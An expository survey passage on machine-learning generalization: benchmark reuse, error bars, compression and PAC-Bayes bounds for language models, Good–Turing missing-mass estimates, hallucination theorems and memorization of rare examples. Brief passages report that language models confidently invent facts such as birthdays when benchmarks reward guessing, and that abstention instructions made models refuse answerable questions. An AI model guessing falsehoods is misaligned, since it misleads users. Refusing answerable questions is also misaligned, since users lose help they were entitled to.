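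By the late 2010s, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. To check how much harm this had done, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Chance could not explain the ImageNet drop, because 10,000 new images are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about 1 point.

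Later and better models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones did. This counts against overfitting to the old test sets, which seemed the obvious explanation. Overfitting should have hurt later models most, because their designers had had more rounds of feedback. Each additional point on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

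Recht and colleagues blamed small differences between the old and new images. They had asked paid workers which candidate images showed a given object, and built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. Compared with the original test set, models scored 2 points higher on the images that workers chose most often, and 12 points lower on images that workers chose about as often as the original ones. An apparently minor choice about which images to include therefore affected scores more than years of reusing the original test set.

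The study doesn't rule out that reusing the test set inflated scores, because inflating every model's score by the same amount would leave the ranking and the slopes unchanged. It is also unclear why there was so little overfitting. One possibility is that researchers tested only a narrow range of similar models, so the effective number of entries was small. The result also covers only image classifiers. Language models are trained on text from the web, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, and a model trained on the answers can score well without any tuning on the test set.

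### Error bars on benchmark scores

A benchmark score is uncertain even if nobody has used the questions before. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a fraction s of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(s(1 − s)/n),

and the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it contains the true score about 95% of the time. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 questions. A score of 85% on it has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the range is 5.5 points either way. With 5,000 questions it would be 1 point either way. Hoeffding's inequality would give almost 11 points for HumanEval. The standard error is smaller because it uses the observed score, but it relies on an approximation that needs a fairly large number of questions.

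The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Miller corrects for this with *clustered* standard errors. For every pair of questions on the same passage, this method multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average. It sums these products, counting each pair twice, divides the sum by n², and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. If a model tends to do well or badly on whole passages, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

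For DROP, the standard error grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about three times as large. Its 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Comparisons between two models can be more precise than the separate scores suggest. If both models answer the same questions, a hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose each score has a standard error of 1 point. If the scores are treated as unrelated, their difference has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, that standard error falls to 1 point.

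Language models' scores also vary between runs because the models usually choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such corrections, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times reduces this variation, but only up to a point. In an example of Miller's where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

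None of this corrects for the bias from choosing the model with the best score. If twenty equally good models each have a standard error of 1 point and their errors are independent, the best score will be almost 2 points too high on average.

### Networks that can fit anything

Training is a much larger search than any contest. A neural network is a rule with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and large networks have far more parameters than training examples.

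Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave random labels to the training images of CIFAR-10 and trained ordinary networks on them. The networks fitted these labels perfectly, without any change to the training settings. On new images they were wrong 90% of the time, the same as random guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same kinds of network fit the training images and also do well on new ones.

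This makes bounds for the whole class H useless here. Such a bound depends only on H and the number of examples, so it is the same for true and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training error and true error is 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large for the true labels too, even though the actual gap there is small.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training reached only a small, simple part of H, the networks should have failed to fit the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also tried regularization, a family of techniques that push a network toward simpler rules. They found that it could improve results on new images, but that networks often did well without it and that regularized networks could still fit random labels.

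### Charging each rule for its complexity

A better bound has to distinguish between rules within the same class. In the sum over H, every rule gets an equal share of the failure probability, δ/|H|. Before seeing the sample, the learner can instead give each rule h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δ × P(h). Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

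true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

In a *compression bound*, a rule's weight depends on the length of its description. If a fixed decoding program can reconstruct the rule from k bits, the rule's weight is 2^(−k). The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another. With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the penalty is 6 points for a 100-bit rule and 19 points for a 1,000-bit rule. Searching more widely doesn't itself increase the penalty, because only the description of the final rule counts.

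Random labels have no pattern to exploit, so a network needs a description of about 166,000 bits on average to reproduce them for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The penalty in this bound is then 107 points, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A much shorter description may be enough for the true labels, which would make the penalty smaller.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to a learner that outputs a distribution Q over rules and draws one of them at random for each prediction. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version:

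average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the weights P the learner chose in advance. If Q puts all its weight on a single rule h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)), as in the compression bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this term as the penalty for adapting to the data.

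### Guarantees for language models

Researchers call a generalization bound *vacuous* if it guarantees performance no better than guessing. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They counted each document as one example and had to compress the models so severely that their output became ungrammatical.

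*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. With 1.2 trillion tokens, storing each parameter in about 2 bits was enough to get a useful bound. LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, was shown to predict the wrong next token at most 47.5% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter version was 58.3%, even though the larger model fits the text better, because its description is ten times as long. By the formula above, this raises the penalty from roughly 6 percentage points to 20.

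The guarantee also holds only on average over the passages in the sample. It covers new continuations of those passages, but not new passages.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose training text grows in proportion to their size, at about twenty tokens per parameter. It finds that the generalization bound improves as these models grow, partly because storing parameters less precisely harms larger models less.

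The tightest recent bounds are for small adjustments to an existing model. If the original model is fixed independently of the sample, it can be part of the decoding program, and only the adjustment needs a description. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted models that judge whether another model's answers are safe in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. In one configuration, they shortened the description of an 8-billion-parameter model's adjustment from 576 bits to 80. For their smallest dataset, of 792 examples, the simple formula above gives a penalty of 50 points for 576 bits and 19 for 80.

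On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 examples, they guaranteed error rates of at most 17% to 23%, depending on the model. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, produced descriptions of 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and every resulting bound was vacuous.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did something similar for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems whose answers a program can check. They trained it without limits on size, then taught a compressed version to imitate the result. The guaranteed accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries was 6–11% below the compressed version's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the model's accuracy before training. The compressed version kept 84–97% of the performance of the uncompressed one, which has no such guarantee.

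Bazinet and colleagues also give a way to bound the original model's error. If two models give different answers on 3% of cases, their true error rates differ by at most 3 percentage points. One can therefore prove a bound for a simple substitute and add the rate at which it disagrees with the original. Estimating that rate requires fresh cases but no labels.

For most practical purposes, an ordinary test is still better than a compression bound. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from separate test data. With 10,000 fresh labeled examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the test overstates a fixed model's accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, however many parameters the model has. Compression bounds are most useful when labeled data are too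 scarce to set any aside for testing.

### Whether the bounds explain generalization

Lamb and colleagues argue that a test on separate data reveals little about why a model does well, because it depends only on the score and the sample size. A compression bound suggests that the model may do well because it has a short description. In their experiments, methods with shorter descriptions had tighter bounds in 39 of 40 comparisons.

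That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the length of the description is part of the formula for the bound. On separate test data from BeaverTails, the heavily compressed judges had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than the LoRA judges, even though the LoRA judges' bound was vacuous. Someone who ranked the methods by their guarantees would have chosen the less accurate one. A short description is enough to guarantee a small gap between training error and true error, but a model without one may generalize just as well.

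Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument gives evidence that large language models have low complexity but does not explain why. The same training procedure can produce a network that merely memorizes random labels, though it usually produces a simpler one when the labels are real. The bounds take this tendency as given.

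## How much of the distribution a sample has not seen

Generalization bounds limit a rule's total error on D, but they don't separate errors on familiar kinds of case from errors on kinds that the sample missed. A learner can estimate from the sample alone how much of D the sample missed.

The probability that n independent draws all miss an event of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which depends only on pn, the expected number of times the event appears.

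| Expected appearances (pn) | Chance that the sample misses the event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 (a one-in-n event) | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

Missing one rare event hardly matters, but a sample may miss many that are common in total. Suppose 80% of the questions that reach a help desk are standard, and the other 20% are spread evenly over 10,000 unusual questions, so that each has a probability of 1 in 50,000. A trainee who has seen 1,000 questions has a 98% chance of not having seen a given unusual question, and could reasonably ignore it. But the trainee has seen only about 198 of the 10,000, and the rest make up 19.6% of all questions, so the next question has about a one in five chance of being new to the trainee. Another thousand questions would reduce that share only to 19.2%.

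A *long tail* is a collection of individually rare kinds like this one. The *missing mass* is the total probability of everything that did not appear in the sample, here 19.6%. This figure came from known probabilities, which a real learner does not have.

### The Good–Turing estimate

According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000), Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. Part of each Enigma key was a three-letter sequence that an operator picked from a book. The book listed all the sequences in random order, but people tended to open it at the same creased pages, so some entries came up repeatedly. Turing wanted to know how likely the codebreakers were to have already seen the current entry. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with him, published the method in 1953 with Turing's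 permission.

The estimated missing mass is the fraction of the sample made up of *singletons*, items that appear exactly once. Suppose a sample of twenty animals consists of six dogs, four cats, three sparrows, two crows, and one each of hedgehog, bat, frog, newt and platypus. Five of the twenty are singletons, so the estimate is 25%.

This works because the animals are independent draws, so any one of them can be treated as a new draw made after the other nineteen. We can then check whether its kind occurs among those nineteen. A dog would not be new, since five other dogs remain, but the platypus would be. Across all twenty checks, the animal's kind is new five times, once for each singleton.

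*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) derives the estimate from the same kind of leave-one-out check and extends it to cases that never repeat exactly, such as photographs. Without the extension, every photograph would be a singleton and the estimated missing mass would be 100%. The extended method counts a case as new if it is farther than a chosen distance from all the others, so the estimate depends on the distance chosen.

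The algebra is short. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because the single appearance can come at any of n positions. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the expected fraction of singletons:

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

A kind contributes its probability p to the missing mass whenever the sample misses it, so the expected missing mass is

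Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ.

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. McAllester and Schapire show that this average excess is at most 1/n for any distribution.

A similar formula corrects the frequencies of kinds that did appear, because a kind seen once is usually rarer than its frequency in the sample. It estimates the total probability of all kinds seen exactly k times as (k + 1)/(n − k) times the number of kinds seen k + 1 times. Only the crow appears twice among the twenty animals, so the five kinds seen once have a combined estimated probability of 2/19, or about 11%, although they make up 25% of the sample.

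### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate is right on average, but a particular sample may be unlucky. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ fraction of singletons + 4.56 √(ln(3/δ)/n).

With δ = 5%, the margin is 9 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 0.9 points for a million. A somewhat weaker bound also holds in the other direction. The typical error is much smaller than these margins. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that, for the least favorable distribution, the average squared error is about 0.61/n. This corresponds to an error of about 0.8 points for 10,000 cases and roughly 17 points for twenty animals.

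These are absolute errors, and they can hide a large relative error when the missing mass is tiny. Suppose a machine has a fault that occurs once in a million uses, and everything else it does is common. A sample of 10,000 uses will probably contain no fault and no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is zero. This is off by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, but it is useless to someone who needs to know whether the fault occurs once in a million uses or once in a billion. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can get the ratio of estimated to true missing mass right for every distribution, even with unlimited data. The relative error is smaller for heavy-tailed distributions, such as that of English words, where new rare items keep turning up.

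The estimate also gives only the total probability of the unseen kinds, not how many there are or how much they matter. The missing 25% might belong to six kinds of animal or six thousand. For a program that examines photographs of skin, a missing mass of 1% could consist of harmless birthmarks or of a rare cancer. And the estimate applies only to the distribution that the sample came from, so counting singletons among marbles from the top of a bin doesn't help estimate what lies at the bottom.

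A learner can be right about cases it has not seen, so missing mass is not the same as error. A learner that has never seen an okapi will still classify it correctly as a mammal if it has learned that mammals have hair and warm blood and suckle their young. Errors on unseen cases are unavoidable only if the cases the learner has seen provide no information about them.

### Facts that follow no rule

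Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A model can use a learned rule to work out that 572 is less than 120,523, even if it has never seen the two numbers together, but no rule would let it work out what a particular stranger had for lunch last Tuesday.

They use this distinction to explain *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. In one case, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited nonexistent cases made up by a language model. To rule out errors in the training text as the cause, Kalai and Vempala assume that every fact in it is true. In their setting, each training document is an i.i.d. draw that contains at most one fact, and the model generates statements without a prompt.

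They also assume that the model is well *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A language model is calibrated if all the statements to which it gives the same probability have, as a group, the same total probability under the model as in the distribution of real documents.

Suppose the unseen facts have a total probability of 20%. A model that only repeated its training documents would never generate a falsehood, but it would not be calibrated, because it would give all unseen statements a probability of zero when some of them account for 20% of documents. A calibrated model has to give about 20% to a group of statements that includes the unseen facts. The model can't distinguish these facts from unseen falsehoods, so the group contains both. The falsehoods far outnumber the facts, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false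 statements.

The fraction of singletons estimates the missing mass, which leads to the following bound. With probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singletons − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The last term is only 0.7 percentage points for a million documents. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of the lunch posts it generates.

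Kalai and Vempala point out that the argument does not explain invented references to books and articles. Most publications appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages, so few are singletons. Those hallucinations must have other causes, such as a model being too small to store every title.

The bound is also useful only when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. A person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The bound is therefore uninformative for birthdays unless almost all of them are singletons.

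### Generating is harder than judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument that does cover birthdays. It compares writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, which is a classification problem of the kind learning theory already studies.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. In the classification problem, half the cases are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly from E. A language model can serve as the classifier if one accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and rejects the others. The result is

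error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − miscalibration.

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The misclassification rate is the probability that the classifier judges a case wrongly. Miscalibration has a narrower meaning here than before. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to all accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

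The proof takes a few lines.

1. The classifier can reject a valid statement or accept an error. Each type makes up half the cases, so twice the misclassification rate equals the fraction of valid statements that it rejects plus the fraction of errors that it accepts.
2. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore generates accepted errors at least as often as the fraction of E that the classifier accepts.
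3. In the training distribution, the rejected statements have a total probability equal to the fraction of valid statements that the classifier rejects. Under the model, their total can be lower by at most the miscalibration. Little of it belongs to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, which is the total minus at most |V|/|E|, belongs to errors.
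4. Adding the errors from steps 2 and 3 gives the bound.

Nothing in the proof depends on how the model works or on its producing one word at a time.

### A million birthdays

Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 200,000 are about people whose birthday is given only once, and the other 800,000 are about 20,000 celebrities, with forty statements about each. Since the people whose birthday is given only once account for 20% of the statements, about 20% of further birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays the text never gives.

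For those people, every date is equally plausible. If the classifier accepts a fraction q of the dates, it rejects the correct birthday with probability 1 − q and accepts a wrong one with probability q. It therefore misjudges half of these cases on average, whatever q is. Half of 20% gives a misclassification rate of 10%, and doubling that gives 20%.

In the version of the bound with questions, |V|/|E| is 2/364, because each question has two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. This lowers the bound by about half a percentage point, so a calibrated model must be wrong on at least about 19.5% of birthday questions. If it gave each of the 365 dates the same probability for unknown people and made no other mistakes, it would be wrong on 19.9%, so the bound is nearly exact.

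The full theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training statements, to allow for unlucky samples. For a million statements, this term is almost 12 percentage points, which leaves a guaranteed error rate of just under 8%. For a hundred million, it is 1.5 points.

Under this argument, the model may know every singleton, and memorizing them can help because some will come up again. Singletons matter only because their number indicates how many other people are missing from the text. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people; in the example, 91% of the people in the text are singletons. The bound also assumes that questions come in the same proportions as the training statements, so users will see fewer errors if they ask mostly about celebrities and more if they ask about their neighbors.

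Real models also get many singletons wrong. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public, on multiple-choice questions with four options. The models answered correctly 54% to 68% of the time, depending on their size, for people, places and other entities that appeared exactly once in the text, compared with 87% to 92% for frequent ones. These errors are in addition to those the theorem predicts.

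### Varying the number of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

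They then trained small versions of the language models T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when there were fewer singletons. They also deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. With 28% singletons, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced T5-small's hallucination rate by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it.

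The extra copies contained no new facts. Miao and Kearns think the copies shifted probability toward statements the model had already learned well, so it generated uncertain ones less often. The theory predicts this trade-off between calibration and truthfulness. But the effect depended on the kind of model. For GPT-2, the repetition had to come at the start of training, and the reduction was only 8–10%. These models are very small by current standards, and the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the relationship than for any particular rate.

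### Can a model say anything new?

A model could give up calibration and still hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look for the weakest condition that makes hallucination unavoidable. They call a model *innovative* if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. When the training data are all true, a model that hallucinates must be innovative. They prove that the converse almost always holds under two assumptions from Kalai and Vempala's work, that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

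If an innovative model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them must be false because so few statements are true. If it concentrates on one, that statement is probably false because the model has no basis for choosing a true one. Suppose at most one unseen statement in a thousand can be true. Then, however much training data the model has, there is a 95% chance that at least 98% of the probability it gives to new statements falls on false ones. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes useless after about a thousand documents unless they add a further assumption.

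The result is less informative about how often a model will innovate. Das and Srivastava derive a minimum innovation rate from the missing mass, but they have to divide by roughly the number of true statements. If there are a million true statements and the missing mass is 20%, the guaranteed minimum is at most 0.00002%.

They also tested simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that innovation and hallucination rates rose together. But they counted a text as a hallucination if human or AI judges did not recognize it as a review, which has more to do with fluency than with truth. They say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

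The argument depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but in science it would make discovery practically impossible, because a model could never do better than picking new statements at random. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces it with a theory in which some unseen statements form a "frontier", meaning that the training data make them plausible without settling whether they are true. If each frontier statement has a 10% chance of being true, a model that proposes them makes, on average, one discovery for every nine falsehoods. At 50%, it makes one for every falsehood.

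A large missing mass is also an opportunity for discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and tested them on materials that entered a database later. The more singletons the training data contained, the more of these materials the models found. For one model, they also checked materials held out from the original database, and both correct discoveries and hallucinations increased with the number of singletons. Discoveries also increased when every training set covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements, so greater variety alone does not explain the increase. When the model went through the training data three or five times instead of once, its calibration got worse and the relationship disappeared.

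The experiment is only loosely connected to the theorem. The researchers counted a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, as a singleton if it appeared once, although several materials can share the same combination. They also chose the share of singletons themselves, so the sample was not random and that share no longer properly estimates the missing mass.

### Saying "I don't know"

The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable, even for arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions from a stored list, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a badly calibrated model of the text people write.

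The bound therefore applies mainly to *base models*, which have been through only the first stage of training, learning to predict a large body of text. That stage tends to produce calibration. The model scores better when it gives real text a higher probability, and if the total probability it gave to its accepted statements were too high or too low, rescaling their probabilities would improve its score. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after this stage and less so after later training.

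Later training can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing instead. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, even a random guess at a birthday is better than abstaining, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They propose stating in each question how confident a model should be before answering, and setting the penalty for errors to match. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

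Models can also abstain too often. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that, in a small test of older models, an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also refused to answer 10% of the questions they could have answered. Later training does not always help either. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can memorize falsehoods they generated during that training.

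Search changes the problem more fundamentally, because a model that can look up a birthday does not need to have seen it in training. Search helps only if the model can find the fact. When a search finds nothing, a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

Other hallucinations have little to do with missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while the related reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Counting letters follows a rule, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the mistake to a model poorly suited to the task. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) analyzes how a model may choose an answer because it appeared often in training, even though the prompt supports a rarer one.

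To abstain when it should, a model has to detect which facts it lacks. Ye and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models whether their own answers were correct. On material from the training text, the largest model classified its answers correctly as right or wrong 80% to 84% of the time. On events from after its training, it did so 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For these recent events, the researchers had kept only questions that the models consistently failed in an open-ended form. This made the test hard, but such questions are also where a model most needs to abstain.

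## Learning from cases seen only once

A learner can estimate how much of D its sample missed by counting its singletons. Singletons are also training examples, so the learner must either use their labels or ignore them. For example, if a spam filter's sample contains only one message in Estonian, and it is spam, the filter could classify later Estonian messages as spam or ignore the example as a fluke.

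Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that when the data have a long tail of rare cases, a learner often has to memorize the cases it has seen only once to be as accurate as possible on new cases. Teachers, by contrast, often present memorizing as the opposite of generalizing, as Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis note in *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization.

### Rare and extremely rare kinds

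Feldman treats data as a mixture of many *subpopulations*. In photographs of birds, for example, each combination of species and type of shot (in close-up, in foliage or against the sky) could be a subpopulation. The frequency of each subpopulation is unknown to the learning algorithm, which may be unable to classify a subpopulation's members until the training data includes at least one of them.

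Suppose a spam filter learns from 1,000 messages, with proportions taken from one of Feldman's examples. Half of all messages belong to 500 rare kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The other half belong to 500,000 extremely rare kinds, each with a probability of 1 in a million. Messages of the same kind are either all spam or all legitimate, and the labels of other kinds don't help predict which.

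On average, the sample contains 184 singletons from the rare kinds and 500 from the extremely rare ones. If the filter ignores the labels of the 184 and guesses, it gets half of those kinds wrong, which adds 9.2 percentage points to its true error. Ignoring the other 500 labels adds only 0.025 points.

A filter built with knowledge of D could therefore ignore the extremely rare kinds with almost no loss of accuracy. But all 684 singletons have appeared exactly once, and nothing in the sample distinguishes the 184 useful ones from the rest, so the filter has to learn all 684 to benefit from the 184.

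### The price of ignoring a singleton

In the simplest version of Feldman's theorem, all labels are correct and

expected error ≥ lowest achievable expected error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons not fitted.

The expected error is an average over both samples and distributions. To generate a distribution, Feldman starts from a list of possible frequencies, picks one at random for each kind, and rescales the chosen frequencies to add up to 1.

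The price τ₁ is the average probability of a kind that has appeared exactly once. If α is the probability of a kind, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

The formula averages α over all kinds, weighting each kind by its chance of being a singleton. That chance is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, as in the Good–Turing estimate, and the factor n cancels in the average. In the spam example, 184 of the 684 singletons each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rest have a probability near zero, so τ₁ is about 0.27 in 1,000.

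The proof is short. A rule that mislabels a kind is wrong whenever that kind turns up, so the kind's whole probability counts toward the true error. Feldman assumes that frequencies are independent of labels, so a singleton's label doesn't indicate how rare its kind is. Each mislabeled singleton therefore adds τ₁ to the true error on average. For kinds missing from the sample, a learner can do no better than guess the most probable label. The best learner makes that guess for unseen kinds and fits everything it has seen.

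Feldman's main numerical example uses the *Zipf distribution*, in which the i-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/i. The example has 50,000 kinds and n = 50,000 training examples. The most common kind makes up almost 9% of D, and the least common has a probability of about 0.09/n.

About 17% of the examples (8,500) are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so the kinds seen once have a total probability of about 0.17 × 0.47, or 8%. With ten equally likely classes, a learner that guesses on these kinds is wrong about 90% of the time, which adds about 7 percentage points of avoidable error. Even the best learner has an error of about 15%, because it has to guess on kinds missing from the sample. Ignoring the singletons raises this to about 22%.

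Most of those singletons are hardly worth learning. More than half belong to kinds with a probability below 1/(3n), and these provide only about a fifth of the benefit. The rest comes from kinds with a probability closer to 1/n. Feldman also proves that if a distribution contains only common kinds and kinds far rarer than 1/n, ignoring singletons barely increases error.

Generalization bounds can be misleading about whether to fit singletons. A bound that holds for every distribution must cover cases where all the singletons are extremely rare and fitting them is useless. Feldman points out that a learner using standard bounds to decide how much to memorize would fit none of them. In a compression bound, for instance, every memorized label lengthens the rule's description and increases the penalty.

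### Measuring memorization

Fitting a label does not always require memorizing it. If a sample contains 500 similar photographs of robins, a network can probably classify any one of them correctly after training on the other 499. Feldman defines the memorization of an example as

P(correct after training on the whole sample) − P(correct after training without that example).

Both probabilities are for the network's prediction on the example itself, and they account for randomness in training. The score is near 0 for a photograph of a typical robin. If a network classifies an unusual photograph correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 5% of the time when not, the score is 0.9.

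The average memorization score over a sample is, in expectation, almost exactly the gap between true error and training error. A network that fits all its training labels but misclassifies 24% of new images therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

If the other examples don't help predict the label of a case seen only once, the learner can fit that case only by memorizing it. The other examples may not help because the labels follow no pattern, or because finding the pattern would take too much computation.

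### Evidence from images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three collections of images. They trained each network on a random 70% of the training images, then compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. Removing one image at a time would have required millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

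About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference probably understates the value of the useful images in this group, because the most memorized images included mislabeled and ambiguous photographs as well as unusual ones.

The theory also predicts that memorizing an image helps a model classify a few similar images and little else. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image in which training on the first raised the chance of classifying the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, but only 35 in MNIST, where the images vary much less. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of these depended this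 strongly on just one training image.

They then retrained a CIFAR-100 network without the memorized images from these pairs. Its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

Some of this benefit is an artifact of how people collected the data. When a training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by more than 40 percentage points, the two images were almost always near duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. Memorizing such training images improves the test score but would help less with new photographs. However, more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker effect, and most of those showed similar things without coming from the same series.

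*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) also links memorization to rarity. It uses a single trained network to measure how well the rest of the training set geometrically covers each image. In CIFAR-100, images with high memorization scores tended to be poorly covered.

### Evidence from text

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying the topic of a question.

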